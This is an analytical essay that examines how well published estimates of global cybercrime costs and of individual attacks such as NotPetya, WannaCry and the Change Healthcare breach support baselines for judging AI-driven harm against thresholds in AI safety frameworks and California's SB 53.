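Economists at the RAND Corporation produced the most extreme figures in 2018, with three models that put the total cost at $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Two of these models leave out the probability of an attack, so they estimate what attackers could destroy if every attack succeeded. One of them treats a cornfield as exposed to hackers. The third model takes the share of revenue lost in recorded incidents, which are unusually severe, and applies it to whole industries. Lukosiute and colleagues reasonably treat all three figures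 as ceilings on possible damage rather than estimates of actual damage.

For their own total, they use a US National Academies classification that separates crimes against computers and data from crimes, such as fraud, that computers merely assist. They count both. Fraud is relevant to a study meant for AI companies worried about hacking because criminals often use it to turn stolen data into money, so the victims of a data breach include people who never owned the hacked computer.

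The total covers money stolen or extorted, the cost of responding to incidents, and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, lost trust in online services, victims' distress and harm to national security. State espionage belongs in the total in principle, but victims can't report break-ins they haven't noticed. Chinese state hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign, for example, stayed inside some American networks for as long as five years.

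The total has three parts:

| Part | Starting figure | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' losses | $49 a year per American adult | × 1.25 for inflation, ÷ 0.30 for crimes outside the survey, × 267 million adults, × 3.8 for the world | $207 billion |
| Businesses' losses and response costs | $726 a year per British business | × 3 for further incidents, × 1.4 million businesses, × 1.8 for the public sector, × 32 for the world | $176 billion |
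| Defence spending | $200 billion a year in worldwide security spending | × 0.5 to remove incident response | $100 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the first two parts to $200 billion each. The table's results come from multiplying their inputs. For individuals, the product is less than the $240 billion they report for the same calculation.

The business figure comes from a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those were harmed by it, at an average cost of £8,260 for the worst incident. The survey didn't cover the cost of the other incidents. Counting only the worst one would give a worldwide figure of $59 billion. The average affected firm reported about 20 attacks, and if each had cost as much as the worst, the figure would be almost $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the cost of the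 worst incident by three, because it probably accounts for much of a firm's yearly loss. That multiplier seems sensible, but it is a guess, and the worldwide figure is proportional to it.

The $207 billion estimate for individuals depends just as heavily on one number, the share of cybercrimes that its source survey covered. That 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults asked about six crimes, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Those six made up about 30% of the cybercrimes against individuals in the FBI's complaints, so Lukosiute and colleagues divided the survey-based estimate by 0.30. This added $145 billion for crimes the survey didn't ask about. They also report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024, and their table of inputs lists 14% even though the calculation uses 30%. Dividing by 0.14 would give $444 billion for individuals and more than $700 billion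 overall.

Investment and romance scams account for much of the unsurveyed crime. Some separate evidence about them comes from Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked workers to run such scams from guarded compounds. Lukosiute and colleagues guess that these operations take between $35 billion and $111 billion a year, based on the number of workers, the earnings quotas that escapees describe and the ransoms that gangs demand. An allowance of $145 billion for all unsurveyed crime is plausible given that range, though the range is little more than an informed guess.

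### How one answer can add $10 billion

Both of GovAI's main sources are victimisation surveys, which ask a sample of people or firms what crime cost them and scale the answers up to the population. This avoids the problem of unreported crime, but it can go badly wrong in another way. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, imagine a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one of them falsely claims to have lost $50,000, the national estimate rises by:

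$50,000 × 200,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

Mistakes in survey answers about losses don't cancel out, because respondents can understate a loss only down to zero but can overstate it by any amount. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission excluded two of almost 5,000 answers because they didn't describe identity theft or didn't fit the rest of the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

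Choosing a representative sample doesn't solve this, because few people are victims and a few victims bear most of the losses. If a crime affects 2% of the population, a survey of 1,000 people will find about 20 victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if those victims' losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half of the estimate will come from one person. False reports also distort the estimate more when a crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported losses may be made up.

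Surveys can also underestimate losses. When losses have a heavy tail, most samples miss the largest ones, so most well-run surveys come out too low and a few come out far too high. The Federal Trade Commission's estimates of identity theft losses went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, swings that are hard to explain by changes in crime.

The survey GovAI uses for individuals avoids some of these faults. It has 10,000 respondents, more than most such surveys, and describes each crime in plain language. Its authors, who include Herley himself, also publish how widely the losses vary. But only about 108 respondents (1.1%) had lost money to bank or card fraud, and their reported losses account for $38 of the $49 average loss.

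The scaling is also steeper than in the $10 billion example, even though the sample is ten times as large. After the adjustments for inflation, missing crimes and the rest of the world, each dollar a respondent reports adds about $423,000 to the total. A false claim of $50,000 would add $21 billion, which is a tenth of the figure for individuals. One respondent would have to claim about $490,000 to double that figure. So the survey probably gives the right order of magnitude, but it is too imprecise for a difference of $20 billion or $40 billion to mean much.

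The business survey is more fragile because only about 150 of its 2,180 firms had suffered harm from an attack. If one more firm had reported a loss of £1 million, the average would have risen from £8,260 to about £14,800, and the worldwide figure by about $140 billion (ignoring any weighting of the answers). A firm could easily have lost that much. Fewer than 80 large firms gave cost data, and "large" means anything from 250 employees to more than 100,000. The survey probably missed the biggest companies' worst losses, so its average is more likely to be too low than too high. The British government itself warns against extrapolating from the cost data.

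Payment industry data on card fraud allow a rough check on the survey-based estimates. The GovAI inputs imply that bank and card fraud costs about $49 billion a year worldwide, before the allowance for other crimes. In Anderson and colleagues' table, which relies on the industry data, card fraud cost about $9 billion in 2010. If it slightly more than doubled by 2019, it reached about $20 billion. The survey-based figure is about two and a half times as high. Some of the gap may be growth since 2019, and some may be fraud that banks don't record because they refused the customer's claim or never heard about it. The rest could well be the exaggeration that Florêncio and Herley describe.

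### Does cybercrime rise in proportion to GDP?

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate global losses from one country's losses by assuming that every country loses the same share of its output. This is partly reasonable, because richer people and firms have more to steal. But countries also differ in how much business they do online, how well they defend themselves and who their enemies are. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, finds that ransomware hits Russia and its neighbours less often than the world average, probably because many of the gangs live there.

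Anderson and colleagues also scaled UK figures up to the world when they had nothing better, but they urged "utmost caution" with the results. The UK then produced about 5% of world output, so they multiplied by 20. GovAI multiplies by 32, which makes its result even more sensitive to anything unusual about British firms.

The total assumes that the rest of the world loses as much per dollar of output as the two surveyed countries. If it loses only half as much, businesses' losses fall from $176 billion to about $91 billion and individuals' losses from $207 billion to about $131 billion. With defence spending unchanged, the total falls from $483 billion to about $320 billion. That difference matters little to a forecaster who needs only the order of magnitude.

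The allowance for the public sector looks weaker. The British survey covers private firms, and government spending equals about 44% of British GDP, so Lukosiute and colleagues multiply by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.44), or 1.8. But much government spending is pensions and benefits, which pass through to households and don't add organisations that could be hacked. If public bodies produce closer to a fifth of the country's output, the factor should be 1.25, which lowers the business figure to about $122 billion.

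### Should defence spending be in the baseline?

Three market research firms put worldwide spending on security in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business survey already counts. Lukosiute and colleagues don't know how much, so they assume it is half.

Whether the remaining $100 billion belongs in the baseline depends on what the baseline is for. An estimate of what cybercrime costs society should include it, because nobody would buy antivirus software if there were no attackers. For the newest crimes, Anderson and colleagues found that defence and indirect costs were at least ten times what the criminals earned. They needed those costs, as well as victims' losses, to conclude that society should spend less on protection and more on catching criminals.

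It is safer to forecast defence spending separately than to include it in the baseline that a forecaster multiplies by the effect of AI. If AI makes attackers 20% more damaging, victims' losses rise by 20%, but security budgets don't automatically rise with them. A 20% rise in the $400 billion of losses and response costs adds $80 billion, which is less than the $100 billion threshold; reaching it would take a 25% rise. If firms do respond by buying more protection, their spending rises but later losses fall, and a single multiplier can't describe both changes.

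The 90% interval is meant to cover all these doubts. Lukosiute and colleagues show no calculation for it, so it is best read as their judgement. GovAI's summary page, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, says the work has not been formally peer reviewed. But the interval is about the right width, since the total stays well inside it if we halve the losses outside the surveyed countries or use 14% instead of 30% for the surveyed crimes. Only an extreme assumption, such as every attack on a business costing as much as its worst one, pushes the total above $1 trillion.

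### Which thresholds exist, and what rise would reach them?

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident involving an advanced AI model. The law, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks, but it doesn't ban models that carry them. The AI company xAI used the same dollar figure in its August 2025 risk framework.

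OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, uses "hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage as a harm threshold. The phrase appears in both the 2023 version and the April 2025 revision, which Lukosiute and colleagues cite as current in March 2026. They read it as $100 billion, but "hundreds" surely means at least $200 billion, which would take a 40% rise from a $500 billion baseline rather than 20%. Companies can also drop such figures when they revise their rules. Anthropic's original 2023 policy referred to a similar level of damage, but the 2025 version gave no dollar amount.

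To find the rise that would reach a threshold, divide the threshold by the baseline:

| Baseline per year | Rise that adds $1 billion | Rise that adds $10 billion | Rise that adds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Uncertainty about the baseline hardly matters for a harm threshold of $1 billion, because a 1% rise in the cost of cybercrime would reach it even at the bottom of GovAI's interval. It matters a great deal for a threshold of $100 billion, because AI would have to double the cost of cybercrime if the baseline is $100 billion, but raise it by only 10% if the baseline is $1 trillion.

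Lukosiute and colleagues note that counting the harms they left out would raise the baseline and lower the percentage rise needed to reach a harm threshold. That is correct only if the threshold counts those harms too. The $1 billion threshold in Senate Bill 53 covers damage to or loss of property, so a victim's distress or a company's spending on antivirus software doesn't count towards it.

### Do the thresholds apply to many small crimes?

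As written, the Californian threshold does not add up losses from separate incidents, so a thousand frauds of $1 million each would not meet it, even though they cost $1 billion in total. The cyberattack part of the definition also requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes a gang that uses a chatbot to write its emails. A 0.2% rise in cybercrime would therefore add $1 billion of harm a year without creating a catastrophic risk under the law.

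OpenAI's dollar figure doesn't specify that the harm must come from a single event, but its framework focuses on harms that are instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual rise in fraud is neither, since banks, police and the AI company would have time to react. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that safety frameworks are typically designed for sudden catastrophes, and they worry that this leaves gradual harms overlooked. A company could prevent a $100 billion disaster while its model adds $100 billion in damage each year through millions of scams.

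They find broader wording in the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess. A large increase in smaller attacks could fit that description, but much of the money in GovAI's total is lost to card fraud and ordinary scams, which are hard to call "sophisticated".

Small crimes arguably should count, because a million people who each lose $1,000 lose as much as one company that loses $1 billion, and they may be less able to afford it. One argument against counting them is that society copes better with scattered losses. Insurers can spread them and defenders can learn from the early ones, whereas a single attack on a payment system or a hospital network can do damage that compensation can't repair.

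A low threshold would also classify many ordinary products as catastrophic. A better translation tool or a faster laptop could easily make the world's fraudsters 0.2% more productive, which would be enough to cross a threshold of $1 billion a year in added, scattered crime. A threshold of $100 billion avoids this problem, because few products could raise all cybercrime by a fifth.

Even then, someone would have to choose the period over which to add up the harm. GovAI's 20% figure is for one year, but a 4% rise that lasted five years would also add $100 billion. It is also hard to divide responsibility among AI companies. If criminals use models from four companies equally and cybercrime rises by 20%, each company's share is $25 billion, so none of them crosses the threshold. Defenders use the same models too, so a fair threshold would count only the harm left after subtracting the losses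 those models prevent, and there might be none.

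## What did the costliest attacks cost, and how firm are the figures?

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so a forecaster needs the costs of individual attacks, rather than yearly totals, to tell whether any past attack would have met it. The usual example is NotPetya, a worm that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017 and that destroyed data in more than 60 countries. The usual damage figure, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's most senior cybersecurity official at the time, and nobody has published a calculation behind it. In 2017 Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, had estimated the cost at $850 million, according to The Express Tribune.

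### Losses at eight companies

Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one estimate of NotPetya's damage with a published method. It comes from *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), which used company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles to identify eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the worm had hit. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million, the shipping company Maersk $300 million and the food company Mondelez $180 million. The other four (Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance, Beiersdorf and WPP) lost a combined $267 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion.

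The eight figures are the firmest part of the record because the companies themselves estimated the damage, but they don't all measure the same thing. Mondelez's $180 million includes $84 million spent on investigating the attack and restoring its networks, and the rest is lost sales. Lost sales are usually larger than the lost profit, because the company also saves some of the cost of making and delivering the goods. Beiersdorf's $43 million seems to consist largely of €35 million in sales that moved from one quarter to the next, and the company lost little of that if the customers still bought.

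The $1.8 billion also leaves out most of the victims. Crosignani and colleagues excluded government agencies, hospitals and private companies because they couldn't find these victims in their other data. They also dropped the law firm DLA Piper and the building-materials company Saint-Gobain because they lacked usable records of the two firms' customers and suppliers.

### Losses at their customers

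The larger part of the estimate, $7.3 billion, is losses to the eight companies' customers. When Maersk's terminals stopped working, for example, firms that shipped with Maersk couldn't deliver their goods. Crosignani and colleagues used a commercial database of business relationships to find 233 affected customers. They compared the change in each customer's profits after the attack with the change at unaffected firms of similar size in the same country and industry.

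As a share of assets, profits fell by 1.3 percentage points more at affected customers than at unaffected ones, which is about a quarter of what the median firm earned. Only customers with four or fewer suppliers in the attacked company's industry had measurable losses, presumably because those with more could switch. This pattern is good evidence that the disruption spread to customers.

The dollar figure is much weaker. Crosignani and colleagues list the inputs to their calculation but don't show the arithmetic, though it can be reconstructed from their summary statistics. The customers in the comparison together earned roughly $558 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. But the measured effect was a fall of 1.3 percentage points in profits as a share of assets, which is far larger than a 1.3% fall in profits. The customers held about $9.1 trillion in assets, so applying that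 effect to all of them would reduce profits by about $118 billion.

The $118 billion isn't believable either. The comparison weights all customers equally, but the largest quarter held four-fifths of the assets, so an effect that fits the average customer may not fit the largest ones. Few people would believe that a few weeks of trouble at eight suppliers cost some of the world's largest companies a fifth of their yearly profits. Crosignani and colleagues call their figure conservative, and it may well be closer to the truth than $118 billion. But if the reconstruction is right, their figure doesn't follow from the effect they measured.

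The standard error on the 1.3 points is 0.6, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, or from less than $1 billion to about $14 billion on the paper's own scale. The July 2020 estimate, reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020), was twice the one in the 2021 revision. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the version in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, still describes the customers' losses as about four times the direct ones.

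Halstead and Righetti point out that comparing affected firms with their rivals can also exaggerate the loss to the economy. Suppose an affected firm's profits fall by $10 million because it can't deliver, and a rival in the comparison group gains $4 million of that. Together they lose $6 million, but the gap between their profits widens by $14 million.

The two parts add up to $9.1 billion. This is close to Bossert's $10 billion but only weakly confirms it, because the 2020 version of the same study would have given almost $17 billion.

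### What did Ukraine lose?

The $9.1 billion excludes Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections. Halstead and Righetti convert the figure to 2026 prices, which makes it $12.4 billion. They then adjust for Ukraine's share of the infections and for its lower incomes, which should reduce the dollar cost of each infection. This gives a worldwide total of roughly $17 billion.

Their second estimate starts from Ukraine's losses. The country's finance minister claimed that NotPetya had cost 0.5% of GDP, or $560 million. Spread over about 500,000 infections, that is $1,100 each. Halstead and Righetti scale this cost by each country's output per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, so they assume an infection there cost 17 times as much. Adding up the affected countries gives $2.6 billion.

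The minister's claim is a poor basis for an estimate. Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, traced it in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* to a news agency article that no longer seems to be online. In that article, the minister offered 0.5% as his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer thinks the true loss could be as low as $200 million. Scaling that figure up in the same way would put the worldwide total under $1 billion, less than the eight companies alone lost. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time.

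The two estimates are inconsistent. If the worldwide total is $17 billion and the rest of the world lost $12.4 billion, Ukraine lost about $4.6 billion. That is several times the finance minister's highest guess, so this total probably overstates Ukraine's loss in dollars. If the total is $2.6 billion, the eight companies and Ukraine account for all but about $240 million of it, which almost certainly understates the losses of all other victims and customers worldwide.

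| Estimate of NotPetya's damage | Amount | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses that eight companies reported | $1.8 billion | Counts lost and delayed sales in full | Leaves out all other victims |
| The same, plus their customers' losses | $9.1 billion | Ignores rivals' gains | Leaves out Ukraine, hospitals and private firms |
| The same in 2026 prices, with Ukraine added | About $17 billion | Implies an implausibly large Ukrainian loss | Still leaves out hospitals and private firms elsewhere |
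| Scaled up from the finance minister's claim | $2.6 billion | The claim was a maximum | Leaves almost nothing for customers |

Halstead and Righetti consider $3 billion to $10 billion plausible and use $10 billion, although the adjusted figure they say they trust more is above that range. The $10 billion figure is reasonable as an order of magnitude. The evidence is too imprecise to separate $5 billion from $15 billion, but it fits either better than $1 billion or $100 billion.

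Dollar totals also don't show who suffered most. A presidential aide in Kyiv said that the worm had disabled about a tenth of Ukraine's computers in one day, half of them beyond repair. Incomes there were 10 to 20 times lower than in the other affected countries, so Ukraine could have borne the heaviest burden even if its losses added little to the worldwide total.

### WannaCry, at second hand

WannaCry, a North Korean worm that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, spread a month before NotPetya. Nobody has made a systematic estimate of its total cost, so Halstead and Righetti infer it in two ways.

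Their upper bound assumes that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. This seems generous, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and victims could sometimes recover their files. They divide $10 billion by 664,000 NotPetya infections, report $17,000 per infection, and multiply that by WannaCry's 230,000 infections to get about $4 billion.

The division gives about $15,000, which would change the upper bound only slightly, to $3.5 billion. Dividing $11.3 billion, the combined loss of the eight companies and their customers in 2023 prices, would give the $17,000, so Halstead and Righetti probably mixed two versions of the same number.

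More importantly, the same division mismatches losses and infections. The $10 billion is based mainly on losses outside Ukraine, but three-quarters of the 664,000 infections were inside it. Dividing by the 166,000 infections elsewhere gives about $60,000 per infection. At that rate, WannaCry would have cost $14 billion. That is probably too high, because NotPetya's victims abroad included several multinationals that had to stop work, but it still means $4 billion isn't a true upper bound.

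The infection count is also uncertain, because it comes from an anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company who based it on what he saw while helping large firms recover. Maersk's records allow a partial check on the cost per infection. The company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers and lost $300 million, or about $6,100 per machine, not counting harm to its customers.

Halstead and Righetti's other estimate starts from WannaCry's cost to the English health service. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) put the cost to hospitals and specialist clinics at £5.9 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from this to the rest of the health service and then to the world, which gives around $1 billion. They rightly have little confidence in the result, since Britain's health department put the cost at £92 million, more than 15 times Ghafur and colleagues' figure. If the world economy lost the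 same share as the health service, the two starting figures would give worldwide losses of $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

Extrapolating from a well-known victim is risky. The health service is known for WannaCry because the worm hit it hard, so an average organisation presumably lost a smaller share of its budget. This makes the $68 billion figure very hard to believe and the $4.4 billion figure somewhat less plausible.

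Outside these calculations, the most common figure for WannaCry is $4 billion. It supposedly came from Cyence, but other articles attribute a figure of $8 billion to the same firm, and Halstead and Righetti couldn't find the original source for either figure. Their range of $1 billion to $4 billion is a fair guess, but its upper end is more uncertain than they allow.

### How poor are the older figures?

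Worms did a lot of damage around the turn of the century, but the published cost figures, some of them much higher than NotPetya's, deserve very little trust. In statements and documents from a single congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates for SoBig, a worm that spread by email and sent spam from infected computers, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. A popular website puts the cost of Melissa, a 1999 email worm, at more than $1 billion without citing a source. Melissa's creator admitted to causing more than $80 million in damage in a plea agreement, which is only a minimum but was accepted by both prosecutors and the defendant.

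Many of the largest damage figures come from Mi2g, a London security company that used a secret model. Its figures imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI grew 1.6-fold. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if Johansmeyer's damage figure for 1999 is right and losses then grew at the survey's rate, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion, not the $120 billion implied by Mi2g's figures. They wouldn't be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

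Johansmeyer has compiled the fullest collection of such estimates. The current version, in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources and covers 24 events between 1998 and 2024. Each event cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices and affected a significant number of victims. He leaves out attacks on a single company, however expensive. In a War on the Rocks article about an earlier version, he gave the Equifax breach as an example.

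Where sources disagreed, the earlier version used the higher estimate. This was sensible for Johansmeyer's purpose of showing that cyber catastrophes cost less than people fear, because if even inflated losses look modest, the real ones must too. The 24 events together cost about $356 billion, not much more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone.

A deliberately high cost estimate can't serve as a baseline. Multiplying it by AI's effect gives an upper bound on the added harm, which is easy to mistake for a forecast.

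In the current version, Johansmeyer chooses figures by judgement. For the 1998 Chernobyl virus, his only source put the damage between $250 million and "several billion". He settled on $1 billion and called the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

He still favours high figures for the old worms. He discards the $80 million estimate for Melissa as an outlier. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, he picks the higher group of estimates because it includes Mi2g's figure, and he counts other experts' criticism of Mi2g as a sign of its credibility. That criticism is weak evidence of credibility, because the critics' complaint is that nobody can check Mi2g's numbers. Those three worms, plus a fourth whose figure he also took from Mi2g, make up $204 billion of the $356 billion.

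For recent events he tends to use lower estimates. Estimates for the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, run from $1 billion to $15.8 billion, and he uses $1 billion. He wrote in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that insurance executives had privately told him this was more realistic. They may well be right, and the $15.8 billion probably comes from multiplying the number of leaked records by a fixed cost per record, which works badly for large breaches, but nobody gave him a similar private correction for the older SoBig figures.

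This difference in treatment affects the trend that the catalogue appears to show. Some 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004, and Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes have become rarer and milder. If the figures for those seven years are ten times too high, the losses for that period fall from $293 billion to $29 billion, less than the $63 billion for the years since. The average yearly loss would then be only slightly higher before the end of 2004 than after it.

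Johansmeyer's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, puts NotPetya's cost roughly 30% below the average for such events, although his own figures ($11.9 billion against an average of $14.8 billion) put it 20% below. With the early losses cut to a tenth, NotPetya's cost is instead more than three times the average.

Agreement between lists does little to confirm the figures. *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, from the insurance data company Verisk, puts the cost of SoBig at $37 billion, MyDoom at $38 billion and ILOVEYOU at $15 billion, the same amounts that Johansmeyer selects. Both probably draw on the same few estimates, which websites have copied from one another for twenty years. The dollar figures are close to useless to a forecaster, but the old worms still provide some evidence of how often such attacks happened and how many machines they reached.

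### Two recent attacks with better accounts

In February 2024 a ransomware gang broke into Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that processes insurance claims for much of American medicine. Pharmacies and doctors couldn't bill for their work, in some cases for weeks. UnitedHealth had to report the cost to shareholders every quarter, so its accounts show how the estimate grew. In April 2024 it expected to lose up to $1.6 billion that year. By the end of the year it had raised the estimate to about $3.1 billion, with $2.2 billion spent on the response and the rest lost to disrupted business.

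Johansmeyer's catalogue still has the April forecast of $1.6 billion. Lists often keep early figures because the press covers an attack while it is news. Cyence's early figure for NotPetya, $850 million, was also less than half of what eight companies later reported.

The $3.1 billion is as firm as any figure for a large attack, but it covers only UnitedHealth's own costs. It leaves out the interest that clinics paid on emergency loans and the hours their staff spent on paper claims. The unpaid bills were mostly delayed payments, and UnitedHealth lent providers billions of dollars to cover them, so adding the bills or the loans to the total would overstate the damage. The $22 million ransom was less than 1% of that $3.1 billion.

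The cost estimate for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, covers the whole UK rather than the company alone. JLR shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 and built no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber events, put the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

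Most of the £1.9 billion is lost production at JLR and its suppliers. That is easier to estimate than the harm from a worm, because we know roughly how many cars JLR normally builds and which factories stopped. The estimate still depends on assumptions about how long recovery would take and how much of the lost production JLR would make up later, because the centre published it in October 2025, before production had fully recovered. JLR's accounts for the quarter to September show £196 million in direct costs from the attack, about a tenth of the centre's total.

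The UnitedHealth and Cyber Monitoring Centre figures can't be compared directly with the $10 billion figure for NotPetya. UnitedHealth's covers one company worldwide, the Cyber Monitoring Centre's covers one country, and NotPetya's is meant to cover customers everywhere. By UnitedHealth's method, the largest loss to a single company from NotPetya was Merck's $670 million, less than a quarter of UnitedHealth's loss from the Change Healthcare attack.

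These two cases also show how much a list of catastrophes depends on the definition. Johansmeyer's catalogue includes Change Healthcare, where the gang attacked only one company but thousands of others depended on it, and leaves out Equifax, where almost half of all Americans had their data stolen. The catalogue also includes the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was caused by a security company's faulty software update. The outage is relevant to a study of how much computer failures can cost, but a baseline for attacks should exclude it.

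### Do famous attacks make a fair reference class?

WannaCry and NotPetya are the past attacks closest to those that Halstead and Righetti wanted to forecast. But the scale of their damage is the reason people have heard of these worms and economists have studied at least one of them. EternalRocks, another 2017 worm, used seven of the leaked American hacking tools, compared with WannaCry's two, but it did little harm, and no list of costly attacks includes it.

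Leaving out the failures can bias a forecast badly or hardly at all, depending on how many attacks the forecaster multiplies the average cost by. Suppose attackers release ten worms in a decade. Eight cost $50 million each, one costs $1 billion and one costs $10 billion, for a total of $11.4 billion. Only the two costliest become famous, and they average $5.5 billion. Multiplying that average by ten, for all the worms, gives $55 billion, almost five times the actual total. Multiplying it by two, for the famous worms, gives $11 billion, which is nearly right.

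So the average cost and the number of attacks have to come from the same set of cases. Mixing sets is riskier when forecasting AI's effect, because AI may well increase the number of attempts, and many could fail with little notice, as EternalRocks did.

The damage from WannaCry and NotPetya may understate what such attacks can do. WannaCry contained a kill switch that stopped it from locking a machine's files if a certain web address existed. Seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address, which prevented most of the remaining damage. NotPetya spread by itself only inside an organisation's network, and it got into most networks through Ukrainian tax software. Both worms relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya, so machines with current updates had at least some protection. Halstead and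 Righetti conclude that modest changes to the code could have made either worm far more destructive.

Luck both raised and lowered losses. NotPetya nearly wiped out all of Maersk's data, and one vital backup survived only because a power cut had taken a computer in Ghana offline shortly before the worm arrived. Without that power cut, Maersk's loss would surely have been much more than $300 million.

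The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different parts of the forecast. Choosing famous cases distorts the average cost of past attacks. The worms' limits matter for predicting whether future attackers will cause more damage, which depends on why each limit existed. WannaCry's kill switch looks like a mistake, and attackers will keep making mistakes. NotPetya's focus on Ukraine was at least partly a choice, which another government might repeat but a lone hacker bent on destruction would not.

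A baseline is meant to describe attackers without AI, so it should include their mistakes. If AI helps attackers write worms with fewer errors, as Halstead and Righetti expect, the harm multiplier should account for that improvement. A forecaster who raises WannaCry's cost to what it would have been without the kill switch, and then applies a multiplier for better code, counts the same improvement twice.

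## What happened to harm when attackers gained new means in the past?

Loss records can supply a baseline, but they can't show how much harm rises when attackers become more capable. To estimate that, a forecaster needs past cases in which attackers suddenly gained or lost a capability and somebody measured what followed. Only a few such cases exist, and in most of them researchers counted attacks, not costs.

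### The Shadow Brokers leak as an experiment

The most informative case is the Shadow Brokers' leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which preceded the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. One of the tools, EternalBlue, reportedly took NSA analysts nearly a year to develop. The agency finished it by 2012 and used it in secret for at least five years.

Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" only for exploits that can take over a machine without any action by the victim and that work against software on more than 10 million systems. EternalBlue is an elite exploit, and about 400 million systems were vulnerable to it before Microsoft released a patch.

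| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Russian state hackers start work on NotPetya |
| February 2017 | Researchers find an early WannaCry that can't yet spread; NotPetya's makers may already have the stolen tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch, after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools |
| 12 May 2017 | North Korea's WannaCry spreads |
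| 27 June 2017 | Russia's NotPetya spreads |

Halstead and Righetti call this a natural experiment, because an outside event changed what attackers could do. They count no major worm from 2009 to 2016, two within 74 days of the leak, and none from then until 2023, when their data end. (They leave out Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, because they doubt that it did enough economic damage to qualify.)

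A forecaster can't calculate a harm multiplier from these counts because they include no major worms in the years before the leak, and any multiple of zero is zero. The forecaster can only state the added harm in dollars, which is about $11 billion to $14 billion by GovAI's estimates for the two worms.

Even that may attribute too much harm to the leak. If NotPetya's makers had the tools in February, publication in April didn't enable their attack, and the leak could account only for WannaCry's $1 billion to $4 billion in harm. Halstead and Righetti also think that Russia could probably build elite exploits itself, though North Korea probably couldn't. Russia may have had its own exploits but preferred to save them for espionage and build a worm with leaked ones, which were losing their value anyway.

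### Why did only states release major worms?

Participants in GovAI's survey estimated that the world has about a million hobbyist hackers and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, but only 15 to 55 states with strong cyber forces. All of them could download the leaked tools, yet both major worms came from states. The rest may have lacked the skill, the time or the will, and each explanation implies a different effect from AI.

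Lone hackers may have lacked the skill to build a worm even with a leaked exploit, which is only one part of it. They would still have had to write and test the rest, and even WannaCry, which state hackers made, contained many errors. If lack of skill was the obstacle, an AI model that could only write exploits would add little harm, because lone hackers still couldn't finish the worm. Halstead and Righetti doubt that AI models will gain one skill without the other, since writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general coding ability. A model that helped with both would help lone hackers more than the leak did.

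Attackers had little time to use the leaked tools because Microsoft had released its patch a month before the leak. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm using the tools would have been effective for only about three months after the leak. On their assumptions, WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months to write, not counting the exploit. A lone hacker who started on the day of the leak could have finished in time only if the lowest estimate is right. North Korea and Russia had started months earlier and needed only the exploit.

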